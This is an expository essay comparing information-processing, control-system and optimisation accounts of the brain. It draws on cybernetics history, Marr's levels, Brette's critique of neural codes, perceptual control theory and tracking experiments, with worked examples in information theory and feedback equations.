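# Is the brain an optimisation machine, a control system or an information processor?

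## What the three descriptions claim

The human brain receives signals from the eyes, skin, muscles and other sense organs, and sends signals to muscles and glands. To describe what happens in between, neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers mainly call the brain an information processor, a control system or an optimisation machine. A signal here is a measurable event, or a series of them, whose variation indicates something about something else. For example, a nerve that fires faster as a muscle stretches carries a signal about the muscle's length.

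An information processor is a system whose behaviour can be explained by the signals it carries and the operations it performs on them. When light strikes the retina at the back of the eye, for example, nerve cells turn the pattern of light into a pattern of firing. Other cells turn that into further patterns, some of which eventually drive muscles. Many people who describe the brain this way also hold that it contains representations, which are internal states the brain uses to stand for something else, such as the position of a cup.

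A control system acts to keep a variable near a chosen value despite disturbances. In a thermostat, room temperature is the controlled variable, the dial setting is the reference value, and a disturbance is anything, such as an open window, that would change the temperature if the thermostat did nothing. Control systems usually work by feedback, in which the results of a system's actions return to it as input and alter what it does next. Feedback is negative when a deviation from the reference value causes action that reduces the deviation. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin holds a strong version of the control-system view, in which organisms are collections of negative feedback systems and the variables they control are their own perceptual inputs.

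Optimisation means finding or approaching the option with the best score among those that the constraints allow. The score comes from an objective function, a rule that gives every outcome a single number. When lower numbers are better, as with effort or error, it is called a cost function. Constraints are limits on the options, such as the fixed length of an arm or the maximum force of a muscle. The claim that the brain is an optimisation machine can mean two things. One is that the brain itself optimises, by comparing its options or gradually improving them. The other is that evolution or learning did the optimising and the brain is the product, just as an engineer can optimise an aircraft wing that doesn't optimise anything itself.

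### One reach, three accounts

Suppose a woman reaches across a table for a cup, and someone nudges her arm halfway there. Her hand swerves, comes back, and closes on the handle.

Researchers who treat her brain as an information processor trace the signals in it. Her eyes supply the cup's position relative to her gaze. Her brain combines this with signals about the angle of her eyes and head to get the cup's position relative to her shoulder, then uses that position to derive commands to her muscles. Receptors in her skin and muscles register the nudge, and her brain revises its estimate of where her hand is and sends new commands. The researchers want to know what information each signal carries, how much noise corrupts it, and which operation turns one signal into the next.

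On the control description, the controlled quantity is the sensed gap between hand and cup, and its reference value is zero. The nudge is a disturbance that widens the gap, and the wider gap produces a stronger correction, whether or not anything in the brain identifies the nudge as the cause. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) gave almost exactly this account of picking up a pencil. He wrote that a person wills to pick the pencil up, and the movement then proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up shrinks at each stage. The nervous system therefore needs continuous information about the shortfall, partly from the eyes but mostly from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Wiener noted that patients who have lost this sense to syphilis of the spinal cord cannot pick up the pencil unless vision or something else makes up for the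 loss.

Countless paths and patterns of muscle force would bring the woman's hand to the cup. On the optimisation description, her brain produces a movement that scores well on some measure, perhaps a mixture of effort, time and the risk of a spill. After the nudge, the best movement starts from wherever the hand has ended up, and it need not return to the old path.

To say that feedback guides the reach is a real claim, because some movements manage without it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. So one has to find out, for any given part of a reach, whether feedback governs it and which sense supplies the feedback.

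None of the accounts explains why the woman wanted the cup. Each takes the target as given, as a location to compute, a reference value or a term in a cost function. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) makes this objection to the 1943 feedback paper and the tradition it began. Nahas argues that a goal has to originate in an agent, whereas a machine gets its purpose from the person who builds or uses it.

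### A common origin in the 1940s

The three vocabularies developed together. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but its designers had to think about signals, feedback and optimisation at once. They treated the aircraft's past course as a message, often mixed with noise, from which to extract a prediction. The system whose behaviour they had to calculate included a gunner and a pilot, each steering by feedback. They defined the best predictor as the one that minimised the average squared error of its forecasts, given the statistics of how aircraft fly. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that control engineering and communication engineering were inseparable, since both centre on the message,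 whether wires or nerves carry it.

In 1943 they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the paper about purpose. It defined purposeful behaviour with feedback as behaviour controlled by the remaining error, which is the difference between the present state and the goal. The same year, Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). They started from the idea that a neuron either fires or does not, just as a proposition is either true or false. They proved that logical notation can describe the behaviour of any network of such idealised neurons (with some additions where the network contains loops), and that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, one can design a network that behaves as the expression describes.

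Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* notes that historians often date the birth of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, to these two papers. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* adds that scholars also treat the McCulloch–Pitts paper as fundamental to cognitive science, the field to which the information-processing description belongs. The paper's closing pages also contain the control description. McCulloch and Pitts wrote there that systems show purposive behaviour when they respond to a difference between incoming signals and their own internal activity by reducing it, and that organisms have many such systems, serving bodily stability, appetite and attention. McCulloch later summed up the shared idea in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, writing that the problem was one of signals in closed paths and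 that what went round the circuit was information. Wiener's 1948 book gave the field its name, from the Greek word for a steersman.

### Model, mechanism or history

Real networks of neurons change as an animal learns. McCulloch and Pitts argued that a fictitious network whose connections never change can replace such a network on paper and give the same results. But they warned that they did not consider this equivalence "a factual explanation". They saw learning as an enduring physical change and the fictitious network as a mathematical convenience.

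A sentence of the form "the brain is a such-and-such" can make three different claims. The first is that the description is a useful model, one that predicts what people and animals do. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) compared a computer program that describes a person's thinking to a differential equation that describes an electrical circuit. The equation can be exactly right even though the circuit doesn't solve equations. The second claim is much stronger. It is that the description names the mechanism, so something in the brain carries the signals, closes the loop or computes the cost that the description refers to. The third claim is that the description explains how the brain came to be as it is, through evolution, development or learning.

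A model can predict behaviour well without describing the mechanism that produces it. In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) describe an example from Cooper's earlier work. Volunteers diagnosed a series of virtual patients, asking about as few symptoms as they could and learning from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. The experimenters then tried to reproduce the results with three kinds of model. One updated probabilities, one strengthened associations, and one tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects when given suitable extra assumptions about memory, noise or starting beliefs, so the experimenters could not tell from the behaviour alone which kind of process had produced it.

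A system's failures can reveal more about how it works than its normal operation does. Feedback that is too strong or arrives too late makes a steering mechanism overshoot, then overcorrect by more each time until it swings out of control. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did this to voluntary movement. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a patient who seems normal at rest but who, when carrying a glass of water to the mouth, makes wider and wider swings until the water spills. This is better evidence for a feedback loop than any number of smooth reaches, because fewer mechanisms would produce a growing oscillation. It is still an analogy between two patterns of failure, and it does not trace the loop through the brain or show how much a healthy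 reach depends on one.

Historical claims are harder to test. Cooper and Peebles point out that cognitive scientists typically appeal to evolution to explain why a brain computes what it does, and that these explanations are more speculative than answers about what it computes. Some biologically minded theorists reject the usual appeal outright. Brizio and Tirassa (2016) argue in *Biological Agency* that evolution produces ways of living that are compatible with the world, rather than climbing towards an optimum, and that nervous systems first succeeded because they coordinated movement. The claim about nervous systems is also historical, and it favours the control description.

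One of these claims could be true of the woman's reach and another false. A cost function might predict her hand's path to the millimetre even though nothing in her brain computes a cost, because years of practice have left her with a feedback loop whose settings happen to produce low-cost movements. Optimisation would then be a good model of the reach and a fair account of how she learned it, but not the mechanism that controls it.

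### Marr's three levels

The vision researcher David Marr proposed the best-known scheme for sorting such claims. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) counted four nearly independent levels of description, but he later settled on three. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The level of algorithm and representation covers the procedure and the form in which the system holds its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts.

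Marr's own example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. It should add rather than multiply because buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition is the only operation that meets all these constraints. The register might use the procedure schoolchildren learn, writing the numbers in Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying. Gears, transistors or a child's brain could all run this procedure.

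Optimisation usually sits at the computational level. Saying that a reach minimises effort and error states the problem but leaves open how the brain solves it. Newell and colleagues worked at the level of the procedure. They specified memories, elementary operations and rules for combining them, and said they were not concerned with the physical structures underneath. Control theory is harder to place because it can describe all three levels. "Keep the gap at zero" states a problem, "push harder the wider the gap" is a procedure, and a nerve running from a muscle to the spinal cord and back is a physical part. Marr discussed a housefly that turns in flight to keep a moving target in the centre of its view, correcting its course within about 21 milliseconds. An engineer would call that a control system, but Marr called it a simple information-processing task. The fly needs the target's angle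 and speed across its eye and probably has no picture of the world, which is why it will also chase a falling leaf.

Marr considered the computational level the most important, arguing that one cannot understand flight by studying only feathers. Cooper and Peebles disagree. They object that a theory that states only the problem does not predict reaction times, one of psychology's main measurements, and that its defenders can blame any failed prediction on limits of memory or attention. They also ask whether the whole person or some part, such as working memory, is supposed to be solving the problem. The same question applies to claims about the brain. A circuit that steadies the eyes may be a control system in the strictest sense even if the brain as a whole is not.

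### Newell's control system

People who use one of these labels often use another as well. Allen Newell helped found the information-processing school in psychology, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) records that from 1955 he aimed to understand the mind by simulating it on computers. An early result was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a classic logic textbook. Its creators divided an organism into receptors, effectors and a control system that joins them, and called their work "mostly a theory of the control system". In a 1990 passage that Brizio and Tirassa quote, Newell still described the mind as "the control system that guides the behaving organism".

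Newell used "control system" more loosely than an engineer does. The Logic Theorist's "control system" is whatever directs behaviour, and the 1958 theory leaves out most questions about the senses and the muscles, through which any feedback loop with the world would have to pass. In 1990 Newell also allowed that one could treat the mind as a single function from everything an organism has ever met to whatever it does next, which involves no feedback loop. Nearly everyone can agree that the mind is a control system in this loose sense, and Brizio and Tirassa report that nearly everyone does. They accept the label too, but reject the view that the mind works by computation.

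## The brain as an information processor

The woman who reached for the cup could have learned where it was by seeing it, feeling it against her sleeve, or hearing a friend say it was by her left hand. Light, pressure and sound have little in common physically, yet each can lead to the same reach. Her hand would have gone to the same place whether the friend whispered or shouted "left", but the other way if the friend had said "right" at the same volume. A purely physical account has to treat each of these cases separately. The best argument for describing the brain as an information processor is that we can instead group them by the message they carry about the cup, and predict from that message where her hand will go.

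Some of the best evidence that the brain is an information processor comes from hearing, and was put forward by one of the view's main critics, Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Institut de la Vision in Paris. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) points out that a cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then look towards its source. By then the sound has stopped, so the cat can't be using simple feedback, such as turning its head until the sound is equally loud in both ears. People also judge a sound's horizontal direction consistently across large changes in the signals that reach their ears. Even the delay between the two ears, an obvious clue to direction, varies with the sound's mix of frequencies. The behaviour tracks the position of the source, and Brette doubts that theories built on feedback alone can explain this.

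Models of what the brain computes also make predictions that can turn out wrong. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, lists some successful models: the brain sees depth by computing the disparity between the images in the two eyes, and guides reaching by computing the displacement from hand to target. For colour vision, Richmond cites as accepted a model in which the brain subtracts the signal of one type of cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, from that of another. Each type responds best to different wavelengths. If the brain only added the signals, an experimenter could make a red light and a green light indistinguishable by adjusting their brightness until the totals matched. Most people can still tell the lights apart, as the subtraction model predicts.

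The psychologist C. R. Gallistel makes a similar argument about animals that navigate by the sun. An insect flying due east has the sun ahead of it in the morning and behind it by late afternoon, so it must change its angle to the sun through the day to hold its course. Gallistel concludes that its brain must subtract the sun's current compass direction from the direction it wants to fly. The subtraction predicts which way the insect will go, but this doesn't establish that anything in its brain subtracts.

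### Measuring information in bits

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a way to measure how much one signal indicates about another. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a stimulus S and a neuron's response R, it is

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty left after someone has observed the response. Uncertainty comes in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possibility by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the results and reverse the sign.

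Suppose an experimenter shows an animal a light on the left or on the right, equally often. One of the animal's neurons fires a burst for left and stays silent for right, and it gives the correct response 90% of the time. Before looking at the neuron, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light. Afterwards one side has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

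The neuron therefore carries 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits about the light. The figure is this low despite 90% accuracy because the observer never knows which responses are errors. A neuron that was right half the time would carry no information. One that was wrong 90% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because an observer who knew this could reverse its responses.

Later processing can lose this information but can't add to it. If this neuron were the animal's only source of information about the light, no brain could pick the correct side more than 90% of the time. So the measure sets an upper limit on performance even when the mechanism is unknown, which makes it useful where signals pass through a narrow channel. Brette accepts it for the optic nerve and sense receptors, where one can reasonably ask how much noise corrupts a signal and how much of the signal is redundant. He objects to extending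 the idea to perception and thought.

### What counts as computing

Many people call an information processor's operations computations. In the broadest sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, computation is the same as information processing, so any lawful transformation of signals qualifies. The strict sense comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. For each combination of machine state and symbol read, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Computing in this sense means following a step-by-step procedure over symbols from a finite alphabet and reaching an answer in a finite number of steps.

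The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that the brain computes, but not in the way a Turing machine does, because its computation is neither fully digital nor fully analog. A neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, only when its input crosses a threshold, which looks digital, but its spikes form patterns in continuous time.

The broad sense has the opposite problem of including too much. Suppose a system computes whenever its physical states match the stages of a computation. A calculator then computes 5 + 7 because pressing the keys leads to a display of 12. But Richmond shows that a rock also computes by this definition. If we label its state one second ago "5", its state now "7" and its state a second from now "12", the rock has added 5 and 7. If that counts, then the brain both adds and subtracts its cone signals, and neither model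 of colour vision predicts anything. Addition in the brain also couldn't explain why people can do sums and rocks can't.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, make the matching precise. Their definition needs a map φ that turns each state of an abstract computation into a set of physical states. Roughly, the system carries out the computation g if

φ⁻¹(f(φ(y))) = g(y)

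for every state y, where f is what the physical system does when left to run. With a calculator, φ turns a sum into key presses, f is the behaviour of the electronics, and φ⁻¹ reads the answer from the display. An engineer chooses φ before building the calculator. Nobody chose one for the brain, so a scientist has to infer or impose it, and Wolpert and Korbel show that many systems perform infinitely many different computations depending on the choice.

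They also want to stop people from hiding the computation in the map. Whoever labelled the rock's last state "12" had already done the addition. One remedy they discuss is to require that encoding and decoding be easy, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This would stop anyone from attributing a hard calculation to a rock, but it wouldn't exclude a hidden addition, because addition is easy too. A more obvious difference between the calculator and the rock is that the calculator would have shown 13 if someone had pressed 5 and 8, whereas the rock's labels fit only the sum that someone picked in advance.

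Piccinini adds a condition about function. On his account, a physical system computes when it has the function of manipulating states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. This keeps the appeal of the broad sense, since spikes, voltages and gears can all carry the same message, but it excludes the rock, which has no such function. It also means that researchers have to identify what a part of the brain is for before they can say whether it computes.

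### Who has the 0.53 bits?

In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) argued that researchers debating whether neurons use the rate or the timing of their spikes were taking the experimenter's position. They asked which of the two varies with the stimulus, when they should have asked which has effects in the brain. Brette (2018) made his main criticism in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, where he criticised the whole idea that neurons "encode" properties of the world for the rest of the brain to decode. A journal printed the paper the following year with more than twenty commentaries.

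The experimenter in the example got the figure of 0.53 bits by comparing where the light was with what the neuron did, but the animal has access only to the neuron's activity. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, a series of posts on his blog, concludes that this kind of information is available only to an outside observer who can see both sides and knows how they correspond. In another post, he compares the brain to someone who finds Egyptian hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone was discovered. The Stone helped only because it gave the same text in Greek, a language its readers already knew.

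The number of bits also depends on the experiment. In the 2018 paper, Brette argues that a neural code depends on experimental details that the neuron's response doesn't carry, and the example supports this. If the experimenter shows the left light nine times out of ten and the neuron stays as reliable as before, it carries only about 0.21 bits. When the neuron stays silent, its response for "right", the light is on the right only half the time, because errors on the many left trials are as common as correct responses on the few right ones. The silence itself doesn't indicate which of the two experiments the animal is in.

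Several commentators accepted part of Brette's argument. De-Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers often study what they themselves can decode from neurons, and proposed studying what the brain can decode instead. Brette replied that decoding means turning a signal back into the original message, and that a brain doesn't turn its own activity back into lights and sounds.

However, an animal can benefit from a correlation without decoding anything. Suppose food appears wherever the light does, and the neuron's connections make the animal turn left when the neuron fires and right when it doesn't. The animal finds the food nine times out of ten, although nothing inside it has ever compared the neuron with the light. If the connections to the muscles are crossed, the neuron still carries 0.53 bits, but the animal goes the wrong way nine times out of ten. So Brette is right that mutual information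 alone doesn't amount to information *for* the animal, but this doesn't mean the bits exist only for the experimenter, since without them no wiring could do better than chance. The commentator Paul Cisek took a similar position, proposing the term "pragmatic representations" for "activity that doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". Brette is sympathetic to this idea and says his objection is to representations understood as codes.

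### Good predictions and wrong neurons

Another commentator, Dobromir Rahnev, separated "as if" claims, which only model behaviour, from realist claims about the mechanism. Brette argues in his reply that evidence from behaviour supports only the "as if" claim. Gallistel's insect behaves as if it subtracted angles, but watching it fly can't establish that any neuron holds the angle of the sun.

He gives an example of what can go wrong. Humans and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the ears. Researchers therefore looked for neurons that compute this difference, and found candidates in the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem. The neurons' firing rates rose or fell steadily with the difference, so for decades researchers believed they subtracted one ear's signal from the other's. In 2018 Franken and colleagues found that experimenters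 had mistakenly been recording from interneurons, which act locally. The principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas, respond only briefly to a sound from one side. The loudness difference still matters to the listener, so the "as if" model survives, but researchers had matched it to a neural code in the wrong cells. The case is strong evidence against inferring neural mechanisms from models of behaviour. It doesn't suggest that the search for neural signals is misguided, because further work on neurons exposed the mistake.

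More generally, Brette objects that talk of coding suggests causes run one way, from stimulus to neuron to behaviour, whereas a brain and its surroundings act on each other continuously. He compares the coding picture to a bureaucracy in which each official reads a form, fills in another and passes it on, at no particular time and with no effect on the form just read. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that he misdescribes the causal claims involved, and that breaking a system into parts is a coherent and essential way to model it. They argue that a system can contain a loop even if the relation between each pair of its parts is one-way.

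Brette answers with the example of three gears, each meshing with the other two. Any pair would turn, but the three together are stuck, and he says that only the organisation of the whole explains why. The example supports his opponents' view more than he allows. Meshed gears must turn in opposite directions, and three gears can't all turn opposite to one another, so the explanation needs a fact about pairs as well as the arrangement of the gears. The example does show that a catalogue of which neuron responds to which stimulus would not be enough to explain a brain, even if every entry were correct.

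### Are brains programmable?

In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, Brette extends the argument from codes to computers, as part of a wider rejection of engineering concepts in brain science. He argues that a computer is something a user can program, and that brains can't be programmed. Programming means giving instructions to achieve a goal. Evolution has no goal, and it doesn't set the strengths of connections between neurons, because the genome contains no map of them. Learning does change those strengths, but only through particular biological processes, so a cat, in Brette's example, can't program itself to play chess.

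He thinks McCulloch and Pitts's proof about idealised neurons has misled people here, because the modeller has to choose a network's connections to suit each logical function. A disorganised pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer. The modeller can change the connection strengths in a model at will, whereas those in a brain change by themselves, according to the same biology as everything else.

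Richards and Lillicrap (2022), whose paper Richmond discusses, had already argued that disputes of this kind depend on how "computer" is defined. They say that calling the brain a computer is a poor metaphor if the word means something that works like a laptop, but literally true if it means physical machinery that could in principle compute anything computable. A person with enough paper, pencils and time can carry out any program by hand, and before electronic computers existed, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations.

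Brette says that not even a person can literally be a computer, because people aren't programmable. This is hard to reconcile with his own test for programmability, which is whether a user can give a system instructions that make it behave in a certain way. People who follow written instructions seem to pass. It is less clear what they pass as, since the instructions work only on someone who understands them and is willing to follow them, and they don't directly set the connections in anyone's brain. Richards and Lillicrap therefore have a good answer to the claim that brains can't be computers in any sense. But it explains little about how a brain catches a ball, because the ability to run every program in principle doesn't identify any program the brain actually runs.

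The brain doesn't need to be programmable to be described as an information processor. Marr's cash register processes information, though it can only add. Brette notes that the serious debate is over whether the brain computes, and that even Marr thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification. Richmond would drop the definitions. Engineers can model traffic jams with fluid equations without proving that traffic is a fluid. Similarly, he argues, computer science gives brain researchers a language for describing causes inside the brain, and a good description explains behaviour whether or not the brain meets anyone's definition of a computer. This argument settles much of the dispute over words, but it doesn't answer Brette's point about mechanisms. Richmond holds that a computational explanation must describe the processes that actually produce behaviour, so researchers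 still have to check each explanation against the neurons.

### What the processing is for

The figure of 0.53 bits would be the same whether the light marked food, a predator or nothing. Reeke (2019), in *Not just a bad metaphor*, one of the commentaries that sided with Brette, considers this the central failing of codes. He argues that codes imply algorithms that work out an answer without regard to what the signals mean, whereas the brain operates only on signals that already mean something to it.

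Brette illustrates the point with one of his son's picture books, in which a frog takes a potty for a bathtub, a dog takes it for a bowl and a mouse takes it for a slide. An account of how accurately each animal's eyes transmit the potty's shape would miss these different interpretations. Colour vision raises the same difficulty. Species that live in the same surroundings can have different kinds of colour vision, so the statistics of those surroundings can't fully explain what their eyes pick up.

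Defenders of the description do ask about purpose. Justin Garson credits the idea of a neural code with allowing Edgar Adrian, who recorded from single nerve fibres in the early twentieth century, to ask what the patterns of firing were for. Marr also asked why addition was the right operation for a cash register, but the answer came from the needs of shopkeepers and customers, not from the register itself. For the brain, the researcher usually supplies the task. Wolpert and Korbel describe experiments in which researchers set an animal a task and then infer its computations by assuming that its brain performs the task as well as possible. They warn that an organism's real goal is often hard to identify, and that the computation it uses to reach that goal is even harder to identify.

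In the commentary *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), Santoro and colleagues describe the same gap from the perspective of people who build systems to pursue goals. They argue that codes are an insufficient guide for that work and that the richest theoretical insights have come from studying "control, optimization, and learning processes".

Wolpert and Korbel suggest measuring the value of a computation by how much it adds to an organism's viability, which might mean its supply of energy or of a nutrient such as phosphorus. In their scheme, the organism starts with a memory that correlates with its surroundings. It then changes that memory for a while without further contact with the world, and this change is the computation. The result determines the organism's next action, the action affects how the organism fares, and the cycle begins again. They point out that this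 cycle closely resembles a feedback loop in control theory, except that the quantity to be maximised is unusual.

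## The brain as a control system

In a thermostat's feedback loop, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and a comparator subtracts the measurement from the reference value to give the error. The heater responds to the error by producing heat, which changes the sensor's next measurement. In an animal, receptors sense, nerve cells compare, and muscles or glands act. Yin points out that the link from action back to the senses runs through the world outside the animal, so someone who studies only the brain sees only part of the loop.

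Two equations describe the whole loop. Let p be the sensed value, r the reference value, o the system's output and d the disturbance. Outside the system, the sensed value is the sum of what the system does and what everything else does:

p = o + d

Inside the system, the output depends on the error:

o = G(r − p)

G is the gain, the amount of output the system produces for each unit of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

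p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the reference value is 20 degrees and the gain is 99, and let d be the temperature the room would have without heating. When d is 10, the room settles at (1,980 + 10)/100 = 19.9 degrees, with the heater raising it by 9.9 degrees. When d is −10, the room settles at 19.7 degrees, with the heater raising it by 29.7. The 20-degree drop in d triples the heater's output but cools the room by only 0.2 degrees.

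This system never quite reaches 20, because it produces heat only when there is an error. A loop that keeps adding to its output while an error remains can remove the error completely.

### The wind and the umbrella

A thermostat has no outdoor sensor, but an experimenter who knew nothing about feedback could easily conclude that it turns cold weather into heat. If the experimenter recorded the room's temperature as the heating system's input and the heat as its output, the output would triple while the input hardly moved. The experimenter might then look for a better stimulus and find the weather, which correlates almost perfectly with the heat.

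Yin thinks much of psychology and neuroscience makes this mistake, and argues this again in *The crisis in neuroscience* (2020). His example is a man holding an umbrella upright in the wind. The wind and his arm push on the umbrella in opposite directions, and he senses its tilt. Recordings would show his arm muscles working harder as the wind blew harder, as if his nervous system turned wind into muscle contraction. When he stops caring about the tilt, the correlation disappears.

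The equations show how little such a correlation can reveal about the system. Rearranged, they give

o = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

A one-degree change in the weather changes the output by 0.99 degrees if the gain is 99 and by 0.999 degrees if it is 999. These two very different controllers would look almost identical to an experimenter who compared only weather and heat. But if the house lost heat twice as fast, the heater would need about twice as much fuel in the same weather with the same thermostat, so the experimenter would be measuring the house's heat loss.

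Yin adds that researchers often arrange their experiments so that the feedback is hard to see. Charles Sherrington, a pioneer of the study of reflexes, found intact animals too variable and often worked with animals whose brains he had disconnected. Even these animals don't behave like simple stimulus-response devices. A frog with its brain cut off from its spinal cord will still use a hind leg to wipe an irritant off its foreleg. When experimenters moved the foreleg so that the old movement would have missed, the hind leg still reached the irritant. This rules out a fixed link from a patch of skin to a movement, but it doesn't show that the frog controls irritation by feedback, because a spinal circuit could also aim the wipe by combining signals from the skin with signals about the foreleg's position.

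Yin goes too far when he says that linear causation, in which a stimulus causes a response, is always wrong for control systems. Cold weather does cause the heater to work harder, by cooling the room. Some responses also come after the stimulus has ended. The cat that turned towards a click could not alter the click, so an experiment relating sound to movement did reveal something about the cat. Yin's criticism applies when an animal's actions change what it senses during the measurement, as they do in much ordinary behaviour, including walking. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, whom Yin quotes, said that if a runner's muscles received ten identical sets of impulses, the runner would take ten different, ugly steps, because the ground and the body's own motion are never quite the same twice.

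### Loops that set the targets of other loops

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, built a general account of behaviour out of such loops. He called it perceptual control theory and published it in 1973 in *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The name follows from the equations, in which the system keeps p, the quantity it senses, steady. A thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too high will therefore keep the room two degrees too cold.

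A person has many loops, and in Powers's theory most of them get their reference values from other loops. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Powers's book uses the example of driving. One loop keeps the car a certain distance from the car in front. When the road is icy, a higher loop that controls the risk of an accident sets a longer distance. The distance loop sets the reference values of loops that control the driver's foot, and those loops set reference values for muscle tension.

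The higher loop has to act by changing the lower loop's reference value. If it drove the muscles directly, the lower loop would cancel the result as a disturbance. When the reference value changes, the lower loop drives the muscles towards the new value. Yin uses this to explain how someone can hold a painfully hot cup. The reflex that withdraws the hand is still there, but a higher loop for keeping hold of the cup has raised the amount of pain needed to trigger it.

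Yin finds some evidence for this arrangement in experiments on blinking. A puff of air makes an animal blink, and if a tone always comes before the puff, the animal learns to blink at the tone. Drugs that block the red nucleus, in the brainstem, abolish the learned blink but leave the reflex intact. Yin interprets this to mean that a higher loop, passing through the red nucleus, changes the reference value of the neurons that produce the reflex. The result is also consistent with a second pathway that simply makes the same neurons fire.

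Behaviour that goes wrong supports the idea of levels more directly. Pigeons learn to peck at a light that comes on before food arrives. When experimenters arranged for pecking to cancel the food, the pigeons didn't immediately peck less. Yin compares this to sweating. If someone rigged a room so that sweat made it hotter, people in it would keep sweating, because that loop can respond to heat in only one way. An animal that can learn to push a door instead of pulling it must also have something that selects between loops according to their results.

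### Testing for the controlled variable

To find out what a person or animal is controlling, an experimenter guesses a variable, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if unopposed, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted because the subject's actions oppose the disturbance, it may be the controlled variable. If it moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. In the heated room, a disturbance that should have cooled the air by 20 degrees cooled it by 0.2.

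Yin imagines a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. The work tires him, and an observer might suppose that he wants to be tired. To test this, the observer offers to carry the sofa. If the man wants exercise, he will refuse. If he wants the sofa in the living room, he will accept, but he will object if the observer carries it back to the truck.

Yin's laboratory ran a version of this test with six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. As the average number of presses needed for each pellet rose from 5 to 20, the rats pressed faster, and the rate at which pellets arrived stayed roughly constant. Yin concludes that the rats were controlling their rate of food. He argues that theories of reinforcement, in which rewards strengthen the actions that produce them, predict slower pressing, because each press produced less food. A simple version of reinforcement theory has difficulty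 explaining the result, but an animal that weighed food against effort could also press faster when each pellet took more presses, if it badly needed a certain amount of food. The test identifies the rate of food as a variable that the rats kept steady over this range, but it doesn't show whether they did so with a comparator or by weighing food against effort.

*Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* lists several other behaviours that researchers have modelled in terms of controlled variables, including catching fly balls and choosing work schedules for nurses. Most of the precise evidence comes from a simpler task.

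### Tracking a target on a screen

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) had one person move a handle to keep a cursor level with a moving target for a minute at a time. In the first phase, the target rose and fell at a steady speed. In the second, its speed changed unpredictably. In the third, a hidden random disturbance also pushed the cursor up and down.

They fitted three models to the first phase and did not adjust them afterwards. The stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target. The planning model repeated the movement that had worked in the first phase. The control model compared the gap between cursor and target with a reference gap, and moved the handle at a speed proportional to the error. Its gain was 8.64 per second, so it removed about 29% of the remaining error in each thirtieth of a second. The table gives the correlation between each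 model's handle movements and the person's.

| Phase | Stimulus-response | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady target | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| Target with changing speed | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| Changing speed and hidden disturbance | .296 | .119 | .996 |

In the last phase, the person's handle movements correlated −.992 with the disturbance, which nobody could see, while the cursor's movements correlated only .101 with it. The heater's output and the room's temperature are related to the weather in the same way.

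The control model easily outperformed the rival models, but Bourbon and Powers built those models themselves, and the planning model had no input from the screen. They reply that a planning model that continually used the cursor's position to correct its course would be a control system. That is true, but it would also still be a planning model. The experiment shows that this task requires feedback, but not that people use only feedback.

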